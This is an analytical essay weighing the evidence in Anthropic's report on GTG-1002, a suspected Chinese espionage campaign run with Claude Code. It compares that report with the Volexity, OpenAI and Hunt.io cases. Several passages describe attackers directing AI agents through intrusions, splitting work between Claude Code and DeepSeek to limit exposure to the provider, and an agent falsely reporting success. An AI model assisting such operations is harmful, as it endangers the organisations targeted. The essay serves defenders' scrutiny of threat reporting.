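Investigators who publish a report on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, which other organizations can use to find out whether the same attackers reached them too. For example, a report might give the internet address of a server from which the intruders controlled a hacked machine. Security staff at a bank could then search their records of network connections for that address. If they found that one of the bank's computers had contacted it, they would know which machine to disconnect and examine.

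A match doesn't prove a break-in, because several customers of a hosting company can share one address. Finding no match doesn't prove the bank is safe either, since the attackers may have used another server against it. But the search takes minutes, and the bank can do it without relying on anyone else's account of what happened.

### What the report left out

Anthropic's November report included no technical indicators that defenders could search for. It also left out most other details that would let readers check its account, and Anthropic has supplied only a few of them since.

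| | November 2025 report | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | None made public |
| Attackers' tools | Types only, such as network scanners | Kali Linux |
| Numbered ATT&CK techniques | None | 30 counted, a few named |
| Prompts and logs | None | A few short operator replies |
| Victims | Sectors only | One intrusion described, victim unnamed |
| Grounds for attribution | None | Some, in interviews and testimony |

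Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. A security researcher who goes by djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit". In remarks that The Stack quoted, djnn listed what such reports normally contain, including domain names, file fingerprints, numbered attack techniques and the names of tools. djnn also asked what the attackers had taken, who was at risk and how a response team could recognize an AI agent in its network, and said the report contained no answers. That is slightly unfair, since Anthropic named the targeted sectors and described some of the stolen data in general terms, but it gave no help with recognizing an agent.

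Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that defenders could not work out whether they too had been victims. He contrasted Anthropic's report with a recent publication on Chinese state espionage by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign counterparts, which included detailed indicators. Anthropic notified organizations that it knew were affected. But it could see only what the group did with Claude, through accounts it had found, so any victim the group attacked by other means would have had to discover the intrusion on its own.

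Beaumont complained about the lack of indicators, but he also said defenders can already detect the techniques, in which case they lose less by not having indicators. Harlan Carvey, a digital forensics specialist, made a related argument in windowsir's *Views on AI & the Anthropic Report* (2026), replying to a commentator who wanted Anthropic to publish indicators and the attackers' prompts. Carvey doubted that the prompts would help defenders, because Claude had done what human hackers do, only faster. He wrote that a targeted organization probably saw something "fast and loud", with alerts closer together than usual. He added that the prompts might show other attackers what had once worked on Claude.

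Carvey is persuasive about prompts, but his argument doesn't extend to every kind of indicator. File fingerprints would have been of limited use because the group relied on open-source programs that legitimate security testers also run, so a match would often be a false alarm. The addresses of the group's servers would have been much more useful. Even ordinary tools have to connect from some address, and an organization can search its records for an old one to find a break-in that its alarms missed.

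The blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had withheld the technical data while giving capable hackers a "blueprint" for the attack. The second complaint is weaker because Anthropic described the general design but not the instructions that made it work, and similar ready-made software was already easy to find.

### The indicators Anthropic shared privately

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said the company did not want to share them with the general public.

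Sharing details privately with partners is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic left everyone defenseless. A partner that runs a cloud service or sells security software can search its own systems, and can often protect its customers without telling them where the warning came from. But a ministry or chemical company outside these arrangements might have received nothing. Private sharing also doesn't help the public verify the report unless a partner says what it found, and none appears to have done so.

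The usual reason for keeping attackers' server addresses secret, that the attackers would abandon any address made public, had little force by November. Anthropic had started banning the group's accounts about two months earlier, so the group already knew that someone had noticed. By then the addresses would have been useful mainly for searching September's records, which was worth doing because Anthropic believed that the group had passed its access to other teams. Protecting victims is a better reason to withhold some details, since the name of an internal system can identify its owner, but it doesn't explain withholding the addresses of the attackers' own servers.

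### The Volexity case

Five weeks before Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Volexity published a report on UTA0388, its name for another China-linked group that used AI. Volexity's summary, reposted in OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025), describes dozens of phishing campaigns over three months, in languages including English, Japanese and German. The emails led to malicious software that Volexity named GOVERSHELL. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that the firm found five versions of it, each able to run commands remotely on a victim's computer.

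The Stack pointed out that Volexity's report, unlike Anthropic's, included indicators and a description of the group's methods. Volexity also explained why it had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models. It warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive, and relied on the combination of nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) then reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388's. Volexity had to infer the group's use of AI from its emails and malware, while OpenAI had the AI accounts themselves. In at least one case, the hackers had registered an account with an email address that they reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which linked the two companies' evidence. Nobody can look for a link of this kind in the GTG-1002 case.

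The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a firm that investigates break-ins for victims routinely collects malicious files and server addresses, while an AI company mainly sees what its customers type and what its model does. But Klein's statement about private sharing shows that Anthropic had indicators too.

### The case for a Chinese state group

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the November report gives no reasons. Klein gave some in his interview with CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The hackers also kept office hours and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could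 not share.

The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of this evidence. If GTG-1002 used a server that investigators had already tied to a known group, the connection would be hard to explain away. It is the evidence outsiders most need to see, because its strength depends on which server it was and who else had access to it. Klein didn't name the earlier groups. The targets are weaker evidence, since many governments would like to spy on technology companies, banks and foreign ministries.

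Working hours narrow the location only to a range of time zones, and a careful group can fake them. Beijing's working day is also that of Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines. The holiday could distinguish between these places, but Klein didn't say which holiday he meant. China's long public holiday that autumn ran from 1 to 8 October, after the ten days of bans that followed detection in mid-September. He may have meant a minor holiday, or activity outside the dates Anthropic has published.

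Chinese officials rejected the accusation. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story, reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quoted Liu Pengyu, the spokesman at the Chinese embassy in Washington, calling the attribution "unfounded speculation". China regularly denies involvement in hacking, so these denials are weak evidence about who was responsible. But Lin was right that Anthropic had published its accusation without evidence.

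### Why Chinese spies would use Claude

Security researchers also questioned why Chinese hackers would use Claude. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous researcher, asked why they would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Saade, the Cisco researcher, thought the choice odd because Anthropic and OpenAI have large security teams that would probably catch a spy on their platforms. Carvey hinted at the same problem when he noted that Claude is known to log prompts.

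Saade suspected that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington that Beijing's hackers can do what everyone fears. But the group took considerable trouble to hide its location and activities. A group that wanted publicity could have skipped most of that effort and left clearer signs of who it was.

The simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the job and the group accepted the risk. Other cases make this more plausible. According to The Star, Anthropic said in August 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. The hacking group UTA0388 apparently used ChatGPT.

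Researchers outside the AI companies have since found similar cases on their own. In June 2026, Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found an unprotected folder of 2,431 files from an active hacking campaign. Its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), describes break-ins at government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and at companies in Taiwan. The operators wrote their notes in simplified Chinese. They used Claude Code to run commands and keep track of sessions, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for the reasoning. Hunt.io published server addresses and file fingerprints but did not name a group.

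That arrangement answers part of The Grugq's question. An attacker may want Anthropic's software for running an agent but not its model, and can send the reasoning to a Chinese company instead. GTG-1002 relied on Claude itself, so it accepted more exposure than the later operators did.

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a separate campaign whose framework could switch between Claude and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. One of its AI agents wrongly reported that an attack had succeeded. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning work based on the false report. This is independent evidence that attackers' agents make the kind of mistake Anthropic described. Together, Hunt.io's two cases make it hard to argue that Chinese-speaking hackers would avoid an American tool, though neither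 confirms anything about GTG-1002.

### The charge of self-interest

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report. The Stack reported that he accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies that lobby for them. LeCun had a stake in the matter, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

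Neither the November report nor Graham's requests to Congress called for restrictions on open models. But one of those requests, for continued limits on chip exports, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company stood to gain from some of the policies it linked to the case. That is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it has no bearing on whether the intrusions happened.

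The charge that the report was marketing is harder to dismiss. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek advertised Anthropic's lead, and that such disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness. Jones also credited the company with publishing what others often try to conceal. The report was also embarrassing, because it showed Anthropic's safeguards failing against real spies.

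Anthropic would have taken a large risk by inventing the campaign, since it told authorities and victims about it and then testified before Congress. Self-interest more likely affected the report's wording, such as "fundamental shift", or the prominence of the 80 to 90 percent figure. The company's record gives some reason for caution. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model had apparently made up both the flaw and the repair in the published example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

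### What has appeared since

MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign, C0062, appears to rely on Anthropic's report rather than provide a second source. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques and cites the same source for all of them. Its wording closely follows Anthropic's report, including the kinds of internal systems on which the group tried stolen credentials.

MITRE's departures from that report seem to be interpretations of the text. MITRE classifies the group's testing machines as servers the group had compromised, although Anthropic never said they had been taken from anyone. It also describes the data as leaving "over Claude", although the November report doesn't give the route. In a June 2026 analysis, Guru and colleagues list three numbered techniques that are missing from MITRE's list: remote login, attacks on internal network services and compression of stolen files. MITRE's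 entry is a useful guide to what Anthropic described, but it adds no evidence that Anthropic was right.

Anthropic's September 2026 report was a clear improvement. It includes indicators for several campaigns, such as internet addresses the attackers used, and describes each case in far more detail. Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts had largely applauded the report, though it gave no overall figures for how much misuse the company detects. Martin also quoted David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that companies will stop disclosing such cases unless they have an incentive or are required to.

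One of those cases has the outside support that GTG-1002 lacks. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator, GTG-20006, who targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July and tied it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic could have drawn on Microsoft's earlier findings, so the two accounts may not be fully independent, but other companies can compare both with their own records.

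The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, which excludes GTG-1002. It mentions the earlier campaign only as the source of an operating model that has since spread, and calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a weaker phrase than the November report's "with high confidence". The change is probably house style, since the September report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general, but Anthropic may have become less sure.

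Anthropic appears never to have released the indicators for GTG-1002. Others have published lists of supposed indicators for the campaign. ProArch's *AI-Driven Espionage Unleashed*, a post by a technology services company, lists domain names that don't appear in Anthropic's report. An organization that found none of them in its records would have no reason to feel reassured.

The day after the announcement, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, listed in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* the evidence that would strengthen Anthropic's claims: indicators, statements from victims, confirmation by a government, validation by other researchers and more detail on how Anthropic had detected the group. As of early December 2026, only some of the detail on detection has become public. It appears that no government has publicly confirmed the attribution, no organization has identified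 itself as a victim, and no other company has reported evidence of the same campaign.

Bell wrote that the lack of such evidence would not make the claims false. Victims of espionage rarely disclose that a foreign state has hacked them, and governments often keep what they know secret. The silence also slightly supports Anthropic's account, because the authorities, victims and partners the company says it informed could have contradicted it, and none appears to have done so publicly.
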